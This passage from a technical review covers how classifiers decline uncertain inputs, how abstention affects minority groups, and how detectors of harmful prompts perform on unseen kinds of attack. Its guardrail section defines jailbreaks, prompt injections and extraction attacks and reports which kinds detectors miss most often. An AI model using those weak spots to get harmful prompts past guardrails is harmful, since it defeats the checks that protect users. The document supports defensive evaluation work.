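| 4 | Right | 25% | Wrong | 25% |
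| 5 | Right | 20% | Wrong | 40% |
| 6 | Right | 17% | Right | 33% |
| 7 | Right | 14% | Wrong | 43% |
| 8 | Right | 12.5% | Right | 37.5% |
| 9 | Right | 11% | Right | 33% |
| 10 | Wrong | 20% | Right | 30% |

The usual summary is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines it for a finite test as the mean of the error rates in such a column, which is 30.3% for A and 24.2% for B. If a system declined inputs at random, its AURC would on average equal its overall error rate (*When Should We Trust the Annotation?*, 2026), which is 20% for A and 30% for B.

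Papers do not all compute the area in the same way. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five parts, tests on each in turn and averages the five areas. According to the paper, pooling all the predictions first can give an appreciably different result, because the confidence values are rescaled separately for each part. The paper also divides the area by the width of the measured range, which begins at one answered input instead of zero. An AURC from one paper is therefore a poor benchmark for another unless both used the same procedure.

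### Why AURC can favour the worse classifier

Classifier A is more accurate than B and ranks its answers slightly better. Its AUROC for errors, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, is 0.50, compared with 0.48 for B. B's AURC is still six points better, because A's most confident answer is wrong. That error accounts for 29.3 of the 30.3 points in A's AURC, since it makes the error rate 100% when the system answers one photograph and 50% when it answers two.

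Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC for this reason. They argue that the error rate among answered inputs suits a patient who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, but that a researcher comparing methods wants to know how often an input will lead to an undetected error, before knowing which inputs the system will answer. They therefore divide the number of wrong answers the system gives by the total number of inputs, answered or not. They call the average of this rate over all thresholds AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve.

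For A, this rate is 10% until the last photograph brings it to 20%, and the average is 11%. For B, it climbs from zero to 30% and averages 17%, so AUGRC puts A first. It is the probability that, of two randomly drawn inputs, the first is an error and has the higher confidence. On a large test, it depends only on accuracy and the AUROC for errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

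Improving either quantity while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC, which isn't true of AURC.

*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) includes a formula for the weight AURC gives to confident errors on a large test set. AURC weights each error in proportion to −ln(q), where q is the share of inputs with higher confidence. When only one input in a thousand has higher confidence, the error has a weight of 6.9, ten times that of an error in the middle of the ranking. Under AUGRC, it has only twice the weight of an error in the middle.

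Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 in which one method was more accurate and ranked its errors better than another, but had a worse AURC because it was confident in a few of its 446 errors. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC can therefore magnify the effect of the labelling mistakes that auditors keep finding in test sets.

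Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best of 13 methods on five of six data sets. Traub and colleagues resampled each test set 500 times and found that chance did not explain the changes. But on CIFAR-100, nine of the 13 methods had an AUGRC between 5.2% and 5.8%, so reordering them may make little difference to a user.

A particular user will run the system at one threshold, and neither area shows which system is better there. *When Should We Trust the Annotation?* also reports the highest answer rate that keeps the error rate below a target. If the park accepts one error in ten answers, B can answer for three of the ten photographs and A for none. If it accepts one in five, A can answer for all ten and B still for only three.

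### Likely errors and unseen classes

A system that declines inputs should avoid both misnaming animals from the ten seen species and giving any name to a raccoon dog. The usual test of an OOD detector counts only the second kind of error.

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) shows that improving an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector's test results can make the whole system worse. The paper divides inputs into seen-class inputs that are classified correctly, seen-class inputs that are misclassified, and inputs from unseen classes. An OOD detector should accept both kinds of seen-class input, so it improves if its scores for the misclassified ones move closer to its scores for the correctly classified ones. But a system that tries to avoid wrong answers should reject misclassified inputs, so it needs those scores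 to differ more.

A ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with a 19% error rate on those classes, was tested on nine collections of unseen images. The table shows how many inputs it accepted that it should have declined, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the inputs it classified correctly.

| Confidence score | Misnamed seen-class images accepted | Unseen-class images accepted, mean of nine collections | Unseen-class images accepted, closely similar classes |
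|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Softmax probability combined with a feature score | 52.1% | 35.0% | 60.0% |

Energy was better on average at rejecting inputs from unseen classes but much worse at rejecting ordinary errors. With these figures, and with all wrong answers counted equally, it lets through fewer in total only if more than about 30% of inputs come from unseen classes. When the unseen classes closely resemble the seen ones, it is worse at both tasks, so it lets through more wrong answers whatever the share of unseen inputs. Xia and Bouganis let the user set a weight for cases where some wrong answers matter more than others. But the user can't control the share of unseen inputs and may have little idea what it is.

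Their remedy, SIRC, measures doubt as one minus the highest softmax probability, then multiplies it by a factor that grows as an image's features look less like those of the training images. With their settings, the factor is about 1.05 for an image with a typical feature score and 21 for one whose score is six standard deviations below average. A photograph with a top probability of 0.95 would ordinarily be accepted, but with a feature score that low, it ranks below every photograph with a typical score.

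The last row of the table shows one version of SIRC. It accepted fewer unseen images than the plain softmax probability without accepting more errors, but the gain came mostly from images that were unusual in ways besides their class. The share accepted fell from 57% to 11% on randomly generated noise, but stayed at about 33% on plants and animals from iNaturalist. SIRC is therefore a safe addition for a camera that may malfunction, but this version helps little with unseen animals such as raccoon dogs.

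### Testing both kinds of failure together

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods from four research fields whose researchers had mostly tested their methods only against others from the same field. They measured how well each method prevented wrong answers on ordinary test images, corrupted images, and images of unseen subtypes and unseen classes.

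One of their comparisons used a vision transformer, a type of neural network, pretrained on ImageNet. The next table gives its AURC with the CIFAR-100 classes as the seen classes. Only comparisons between columns are meaningful, because AURC also depends on how many inputs in each test the classifier gets wrong.

| Test inputs | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
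| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen subtypes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Seen classes and CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Seen classes and TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Seen classes and house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance, a leading OOD method at the time, helped with two of the three collections of unseen classes and did worse on everything else. Its advantage on TinyImageNet is weak evidence about new classes because the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. On wildlife-camera photographs with some species held out of training, its AURC was 36.0%, against 26.7% for the softmax probability. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they took from the literature beat a simple softmax baseline across the full range of failures.

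They also explain why a good AUROC for errors can mislead. A method that changes the classifier also changes which answers are wrong, so two methods may be scored on different errors. ConfidNet, a network trained to predict when a classifier is right, had a better AUROC for errors than a baseline that averages many softmax outputs, each computed with random parts of the network switched off. But the baseline's training made its classifier more accurate, and on ordinary CIFAR-100 images the baseline had the better AURC, 6.7% against 7.3%.

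Part of the apparent advantage of newer scores may come from rounding. A confident network often produces probabilities so close to 1 that the usual 32-bit precision rounds them to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Researchers who compared a new score with a badly rounded softmax probability would have overstated the improvement.

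However, Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified seen-class images from the tests with unseen classes to keep the focus on new classes, so these tests were not fully joint. This hides the conflict that Xia and Bouganis measured, because a score that accepts more misclassified images is not penalized when those images are missing from the test.

When Traub and colleagues repeated the benchmark with AUGRC, they still found no method that consistently outperformed the softmax probability. They also saw the same conflict. With VGG-13, a small image network trained on CIFAR-100, the maximum logit was better than the softmax probability when TinyImageNet supplied the unseen classes (19.5% against 20.3%) but worse on ordinary images (6.6% against 5.5%). So Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on the flaws of AURC.

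*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes joint evaluation as more realistic but still under-explored. It criticizes the tests of SIRC for treating seen and unseen inputs separately. That criticism applies to the acceptance rates above, but Xia and Bouganis also calculate a combined risk for a mixture of both kinds of input.

### When declining harms the worse-served group

A threshold can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five data sets in which classifiers tend to rely on a misleading clue. They divided each data set into groups by the correct label and whether the clue was present. Every test input belonged to a seen class, so the problem can occur without unseen classes.

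| Data set | Task | Misleading clue | Smallest group in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person in the photograph blond? | Gender | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 |
| CheXpert-device | Does a chest X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest drain | Fluid but no device, 5,467 of 112,100 |
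| CivilComments | Is a comment toxic? | Mention of a Christian identity | Toxic comments with a mention, 2,446 of 269,038 |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | Negation words | Follows and contains a negation, 1,521 of 206,175 |

Doctors treat fluid around the lung with a drain, so a classifier trained on X-rays can learn to detect the drain. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no drain, whom doctors may not yet have diagnosed or treated.

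On all five data sets, average accuracy on answered inputs rose as the system declined more inputs. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell on CelebA. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% to 75% as the share of all inputs answered fell from 100% to 50%, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

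Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which equals the system's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. At a threshold of τ, the system declines every input with a margin between −τ and τ. The accuracy among answered inputs is therefore

share with margin ≥ τ / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

The effect of raising the threshold depends on how fast the two tails shrink. Suppose the margins in each of three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and only the means differ.

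| Mean margin | Accuracy when the system answers everything | Accuracy among answered inputs, τ = 1 | Answer rate, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues prove the general rule for symmetric distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. Normal and uniform distributions have this property. Raising the threshold then never lowers accuracy for a group that starts at 50% or above, and never raises it for a group that starts below 50%. The rule fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the worst group's accuracy started above 50% but the group had a long tail of confident errors.

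The first two groups in the table also show a weaker harm, in which the threshold helps both groups but widens the gap between them from 24 points to 27. To test whether a system treats groups unevenly, Jones and colleagues compare it with a reference that releases the same numbers of right and wrong answers, chosen at random regardless of group. The actual systems did substantially worse than this reference for the worst-performing group.

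They also derive a condition that a system must meet to do at least as well as the reference at every threshold, if all groups start with accuracy above 50%. At a margin of zero, where the system starts declining inputs, the ratio of the other groups' input density to the worst group's must not exceed the same ratio of their error rates. For example, if the other groups' error rate is 10% and the worst group's is 40%, the worst group's density at zero must be at least four times as high. For the first two groups in the table, the density ratio is 0.63 and the error ratio is 0.40, so the condition fails.

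These data sets were chosen because earlier work had found misleading clues in them, and the networks date from 2020 or before. The experiments show that declining inputs can harm a group, but not how often this happens in current systems.

### Remedies and their limits

Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that is applied during training. *Group distributionally robust optimization* trains the classifier to reduce its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of its average loss. The groups' accuracies were then more similar before the system declined any inputs, and declining generally improved accuracy for the worst group at about the same rate as the even-handed reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have. Jones and colleagues left the question of whether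 unequal answer rates are fair for later work.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 method that learns which inputs to decline while keeping the groups balanced. It also cites a proof that a classifier that has to answer every input can't always meet some fairness criteria, so declining can be part of a remedy. But it notes that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, and that declining low-confidence inputs affects small subgroups unequally. The paper's own method decides uncertain cases in small subgroups by making them consistent with the broader groups they belong to. The people in those cases then get an answer, though it may be wrong if they differ from the broader group.

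Declining uncertain inputs may also widen disparities in data sets without a misleading clue. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so a rule that withholds uncertain predictions from a human decision-maker can amplify existing disparities.

Equal answer rates across groups are hard to achieve with one confidence score. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that the rates are equal at every threshold if and only if the score is statistically independent of group. Its experiments compared two scores on three image-text models, without retraining them. On Waterbirds, a margin score, usually the top class's score minus the runner-up's, produced a larger gap in answer rates than the maximum logit did for all three models. On NICO++, another image data set, neither score was consistently better. Switching scores may therefore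 reduce the gap on one data set and widen it on another.

Equal answer rates may not be the right goal, either. If the score separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the classifier would decline exactly the inputs it would get wrong, and each group's answer rate would equal its original accuracy, which is 84% and 60% for the first two groups in the table above. A developer could give the second group a lower threshold if the system could identify its members. Raising that group's answer rate from 33% to the first group's 52% would lower its accuracy among answered inputs from 68% to 65% and increase wrong answers from 11 to 18 per 100 inputs.

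Recent work has done more to identify these limits than to show that a remedy works on new data and current models. Training for similar accuracy across groups has the most direct experimental support, but mainly from the five data sets of 2020.

### What accuracy among answered inputs can support

Suppose a company reports that its message classifier is 95% accurate on the messages it answers, but doesn't report how many it answers. The classifier might have answered 20 of 1,000 messages and got one wrong, or answered all 1,000 and got 50 wrong. The 95% figure shows how far to trust an answer, provided that the test messages resemble those the classifier will receive and include messages from classes it wasn't trained on. The figure can't show that the classifier is useful or better than another.

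At a 90% answer rate, the company gets 855 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 100 messages for its staff to handle. Suppose a competing system is 97% accurate on the messages it answers but answers only 60% of them, giving 582 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 400 messages for staff. If each declined message costs £1 to handle, the first system is cheaper when a wrong answer costs less than about £11, and the competing system is cheaper above that. This comparison requires both the accuracy and the answer rate, because the competing system would always look better on accuracy alone.

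Readers can still learn little about a small group from overall figures. If 100 of the 1,000 messages are in a minority language, all 45 wrong answers could be among them. Publishing the answer rate for each group can still leave the minority's accuracy uncertain. If the system answers 95% of the majority's messages and 45% of the minority's, it answers 45 minority messages, and its accuracy on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. The threshold helped one of the groups with mean margins of 0.25 and −0.25 and harmed the other, even though both had the same answer rate.

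An evaluator therefore needs both figures for each group. Suppose accuracy among answered messages is 96% for the majority and 80% for the minority. Out of every 100 messages from each group, majority speakers get 91 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 5 refusals, while minority speakers get 36 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 55 refusals. The groups differ by 16 points in accuracy among answered messages, but by 55 points in the share of all messages that get a right answer. How much the refusals matter depends on what happens to a declined message. If a person who speaks the language replies within the hour, the minority may lose little, but if nobody replies, more than half of its messages go unanswered.

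## Detectors of harmful prompts tested on unseen kinds of attack

Companies that run chatbots often place a classifier, called a guardrail, in front of the language model to catch harmful prompts. It typically has two labels, "malicious" and "benign". A new style of attack is an unseen subtype of "malicious", so the guardrail always has the right label available, unlike a language identifier given text in a language it doesn't support.

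Such a test is therefore limited by the kinds of attack and harmless prompt it contains. Researchers distinguish several broad kinds of attack. Harmful requests ask openly for something dangerous, while jailbreaks use role play or other framing to get around a model's safety training. Prompt injections are meant to override the model's instructions, and are called indirect when someone hides them in material the model processes, such as an email. Extraction attacks are meant to obtain hidden information, such as a password.

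The mix of attacks in a test can determine which detector catches more of them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared Llama Guard, a guardrail released by Meta, with a new detector, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 3% of benign prompts. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests and 27.4% of indirect injections, while the new detector caught 63.9% and 60.4%. On a test with nine harmful requests for every indirect injection, Llama Guard would catch 90% of attacks and the new detector 64%. With the proportions reversed, they would catch 34% and 61%.

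### What each way of splitting the prompts holds constant

In random cross-validation, researchers pool prompts from several datasets, shuffle them and divide them into equal parts, often five. They train on all but one part, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every part. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, they train on all the datasets except one and test on that one. In *leave-one-category-out* testing, they exclude from training every dataset devoted to one kind of attack. They can also exclude a single topic within one dataset.

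| Test | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | The individual prompts | Sources, formats, labelling rules and kinds of attack |
| Leave one dataset out | The source, with its format and labelling rules | The kind of attack, if another dataset covers it |
| Leave one category out | The kind of attack and all the datasets devoted to it | The two labels and the other datasets |
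| Leave one topic out of a dataset | The subject of the harmful prompts | The source, format, labelling rules and harmless prompts |

Under cross-validation, even the individual test prompts may closely resemble training prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of attacks in which the prompts share one request and differ mainly in the text added to it. A random split would put variants of that request in both the training and test sets. The paper therefore builds a replacement set with 850 different requests.

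### The gap in *When Benchmarks Lie*

Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two contain password-extraction attempts with the same set-up, so Fomin merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

The detectors are *linear probes*. A language model turns each prompt into internal numbers called activations, and logistic regression combines them into a probability that the prompt is malicious. AUROC here is the share of pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt in which the malicious prompt gets the higher probability.

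| Language model supplying the activations | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, each dataset held out | Published gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded scores in the last row are 16.9 points apart, so one of the published figures may be slightly off. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs wrongly under cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 when the prompts came from a new source. Its AUROC on the official test splits of six datasets was 0.997, so testing on new prompts from sources seen in training did not reveal this problem.

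Part of the gap may come from pooling scores from different probes. Holding out each dataset in turn produces 17 probes, and the pooled AUROC falls if their scores are on different scales. The best threshold did vary widely, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But differences in scale cannot explain the whole gap, because the AUROC was only 0.655 within one held-out dataset, BIPIA, where a single probe produced all the scores.

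The next table gives the Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy on the datasets with official test splits. The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, other prompts from the dataset in training | Accuracy, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
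| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Enron is a collection of ordinary business emails. The probe flagged under 1% of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17% when it included none. The gap therefore includes false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text as well as missed attacks.

Results on the same dataset also differ between language models. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the held-out probe caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

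### Recognizing the source instead of the attack

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. In these datasets, any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. For example, every Mosscap prompt is malicious and comes with the same instructions to guard the same password. A detector that recognizes those instructions can classify every Mosscap prompt correctly without learning what an extraction attempt looks like.

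The published dataset sizes show how well a program could classify prompts if it knew only which dataset each one came from. If it always answered with that dataset's more common label, it would be right on about 90% of the 105,000 prompts. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset, its AUROC would be about 0.97, which is higher than any of the four probes achieved on held-out datasets.

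The probes had access to information about which dataset each prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset from the Llama activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a larger set of more interpretable signals. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

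That a probe could identify the source doesn't prove that it did. To look for such reliance, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight in the detector changed when a dataset left the training data:

retention = smallest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with every dataset)

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever dataset is left out. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, which was true of 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B. That number ranges from 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 to 28 with 0.7. A real sign of an attack can also have low retention if nearly all the examples of that attack come from one dataset, because removing that dataset can lower the feature's weight.

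Deleting the 14 features changed average AUROC on the mixed-label datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets, held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Information about a prompt's source dataset seems to overlap with information about harm, so developers can't simply delete one and keep the other. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried raised held-out accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

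On five datasets that contain both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop either. The source of a prompt doesn't determine its label in these datasets, but a probe could still learn how the attacks in each one are worded. The definition of malicious also varies between datasets, so a held-out dataset may partly test agreement with an unfamiliar labelling rule.

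*SoK* (2025) describes a larger public collection, with 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and about 1.1 million benign prompts from 14. The collection labels each prompt with its source, so evaluators can hold sources out. With a random split, a detector could score higher by recognizing the sources.

### Leaving out a whole category

Fomin also removed all the datasets in one category at a time. This lowered the pooled AUROC by another 2.8 points, on top of the 8.4 points lost from holding out single datasets. The table gives accuracy for the Llama-3.1-8B probe.

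| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Most of the drop in performance already appeared when detectors were tested on a new dataset, even if other examples of the same kind of attack stayed in training. Harmful requests are the exception because the two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, are close together in the model's activations, so training on one helps with the other.

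The small drop for jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the mixed-label datasets also contain jailbreaks and apparently stayed in training when the two jailbreak datasets were held out. The one-point differences also deserve little weight, because the per-dataset results elsewhere in the paper imply about 68% for indirect injections instead of 62.3%.

Datasets in the same category can differ widely in how hard they are to detect. With one dataset held out of training at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests.

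### New topics in a familiar dataset

Islam and Surdeanu (2026) report a much more encouraging result in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Their detector, LEG, labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that led to the decision. They removed four randomly chosen risk topics from the training part of the WildGuardMix dataset and retrained the detector.

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic held out |
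|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

The 62.2% is described as accuracy in the paper's text but as F1 in its table. The difference matters because WildGuardMix assigns these topics only to unsafe prompts. If the test for each topic contained no safe prompts, precision would be 100% and F1 would equal 2r / (1 + r), where r is the share of unsafe prompts caught. The copyright figures would then mean that the detector caught 77% of the copyright prompts when the topic was in its training data and 45% when it wasn't. Catching 24 of 31 prompts in the first case and 14 of 31 in the second would give exactly the published scores, so the test may be small.

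Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the detector learns general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorizing words tied to a topic. The copyright result limits that conclusion. A request to reproduce a song's lyrics has little in common with a request for help with violence or fraud, so a detector may have to learn to recognize copyright requests from examples of them.

These findings don't conflict with Fomin's, because the held-out topics come from the same dataset as the training prompts. The collection methods, labelling rules and safe prompts were familiar, and only the topic was new. The same study also trained LEG separately on three datasets and tested each trained detector on all three, so the effects of new topics and new datasets can be compared for one detector. These are the F1 scores for the model with 86 million parameters.

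| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.6% | 75.6% | 67.6% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.1% | 86.9% | 55.3% |
| ToxicChat | 78.6% | 66.7% | 68.7% |

The columns are easier to interpret than the rows because each column uses the same test prompts. On WildGuardMix, training on another dataset lowered the score by 11 or 20 points, while removing a topic from the training data lowered it by at most one point for three of the four topics. Differences along a row reflect both the new source of prompts and the difficulty of each test. Under 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, which tends to lower precision, and the detector trained on ToxicChat scored higher on AEGIS2.0 than on ToxicChat.

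The AEGIS2.0 column probably understates the effect of testing on a new source. About 10% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts share at least 90% of their distinct content words with some prompt in WildGuardMix's training data, so they are hardly new to a detector trained on that data.

Other studies of held-out attack types also suggest that detectors work better on unseen attacks that resemble their training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) left one type of jailbreak out of training at a time. Detection was nearly perfect for three types from the same broader group, since similar prompts stayed in training, and it fell most for the type least like the others. The training set also varied in size, because leaving out the most common type removed the most examples.

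*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports 99.98% mean recall when one of four attack families was missing from training, with no false positives. All four families are attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, and the benign prompts for training and testing came from the same pool. The result is good evidence that the detector recognizes related extraction attacks, but it doesn't show how many false positives benign prompts from a new source would cause.

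### Released guardrails

Researchers testing someone else's guardrail often can't tell which subtypes of attack were missing from its training data, but they can measure how much its performance changes between tests. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set the thresholds of three released prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged about 1% of the benign prompts in a standard dataset. With those thresholds unchanged, the detectors missed from 1% to 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the test set. A detector's miss rate on one dataset was therefore almost no help in predicting its miss rate on another.

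In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on prompts that they generated from official safety policies in eight domains, such as finance, law and social media. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 65.9% on prompts about online communities but 5.3% on prompts based on the EU AI Act. The older 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had 81.6% on cybersecurity and 13.8% on code generation. The best guardrail also differed between domains. Because safe and unsafe prompts are balanced, a guardrail that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67%, so some scores that look respectable, such as Llama Guard 4's 65.9%, are poor.

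These differences don't all measure a failure to generalize, because Kang and colleagues did not control what the guardrails had trained on, and a developer may never have meant a guardrail to enforce the rules in some of the policies. One advantage of the benchmark over most pooled collections is that the researchers generated a safe prompt on the same topic as each unsafe one, so topic alone doesn't reveal the label.

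Public test prompts can also end up in a guardrail's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrails and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks. The paper suggests that contamination may have caused the drop. The new prompts may also have been harder, and telling the two explanations apart would require new prompts as difficult as the public ones.

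Training the detectors from scratch avoids the problem of unknown training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on three sources and tested them on three outside sets, which they did not use to tune thresholds. Neural text classifiers did best overall, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies was competitive on a set whose benign prompts contain suspicious-looking words. Two of the outside sets take their attacks from one source and their benign prompts from another, so differences in style between the sources may affect how the detectors rank.

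### Text from unseen generators

Detectors of machine-written text face the same problem. Their labels are "human" and "machine", and each new language model is an unseen subtype of "machine". *MD-ProTector* (2026) describes separate tests for new language models and new kinds of writing. One test leaves a family of language models out of training, and the other leaves out a domain, or source of text. Researchers train a separate detector for each family or domain left out and average the scores.

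Evaluators can control tests of AI-text detectors more closely than tests of harmful-prompt detectors, because they can ask any generator to continue the same human text. *READER* (2026) gives the openings of human-written passages to four generators that were absent from training, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports that existing detectors trained on labelled examples "suffer considerably from distribution shift". Its own detector was 5 to 35 points more accurate on average than the alternatives. One of the four domains, student essays, was also absent from training, so the essay results reflect both a new generator and a new kind of writing.

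The choice of unseen generators matters, as the choice of held-out classes did for images. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) uses five openly available models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. A detector that detects their output may still fail on text from the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

In *WaveDetect* (2026), a trained detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model, had an average AUROC of 0.60 over 11 generators. Its AUROC was 0.44 on one of them, MPT, meaning it tended to rate human text as more machine-like than MPT's output. Because the paper presents a rival method, there was little reason to tune this detector carefully.

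An update to a familiar generator can also create a new subtype. *WaveDetect* tests detectors on successive versions of the same models. On versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the RoBERTa detector's AUROC averaged 0.31 and varied by as much as 0.55, while that of RADAR, another detector, averaged 0.73 and varied by at most 0.03. On versions of GPT-4, the RoBERTa detector's AUROC varied by only 0.04, so testing on GPT-4 alone would have made the detector look stable.

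## Clinical studies and the images they leave out

A clinic can't choose its patients to match a classifier's training data. Some patients have a disease the classifier has no label for, and others have photographs too poor for it to classify. Studies of skin lesions and diabetic eye disease report figures on both problems.

### Skin conditions with no label

In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a public contest for algorithms that diagnose skin lesions from dermoscopic images, close-up photographs taken through a magnifying lens that cuts glare. Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis using dermoscopy images* (2022). The organizers supplied 25,331 training images of eight conditions, including moles, melanoma and two other skin cancers. The 8,238 test images also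 showed scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions absent from the training images. Entrants knew this, and their algorithms were supposed to label such images "not trained". According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026), 2,047 test images, a quarter of the total, belonged in this category.

The organizers ranked the entries by balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares that an algorithm gets right in each category. The winner scored 63.6%, although it recognized only 1.6% of the images from the category it wasn't trained on. Those images made up about a quarter of the test set, so the winner can't have classified more than about 76% of all the test images correctly, even if it made no mistakes in the other eight categories. But balanced accuracy gave them only one ninth of the weight, so a team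 could win while failing on nearly all of them. Leaving them out would have raised the winner's score only to about 71%.

The winning team prepared for the untrained category by collecting its own images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes. Its result fits the earlier finding that counter-examples help mainly with the classes they come from. Other teams either measured how evenly an algorithm spread its probabilities over the eight conditions or let it give all eight a low probability.

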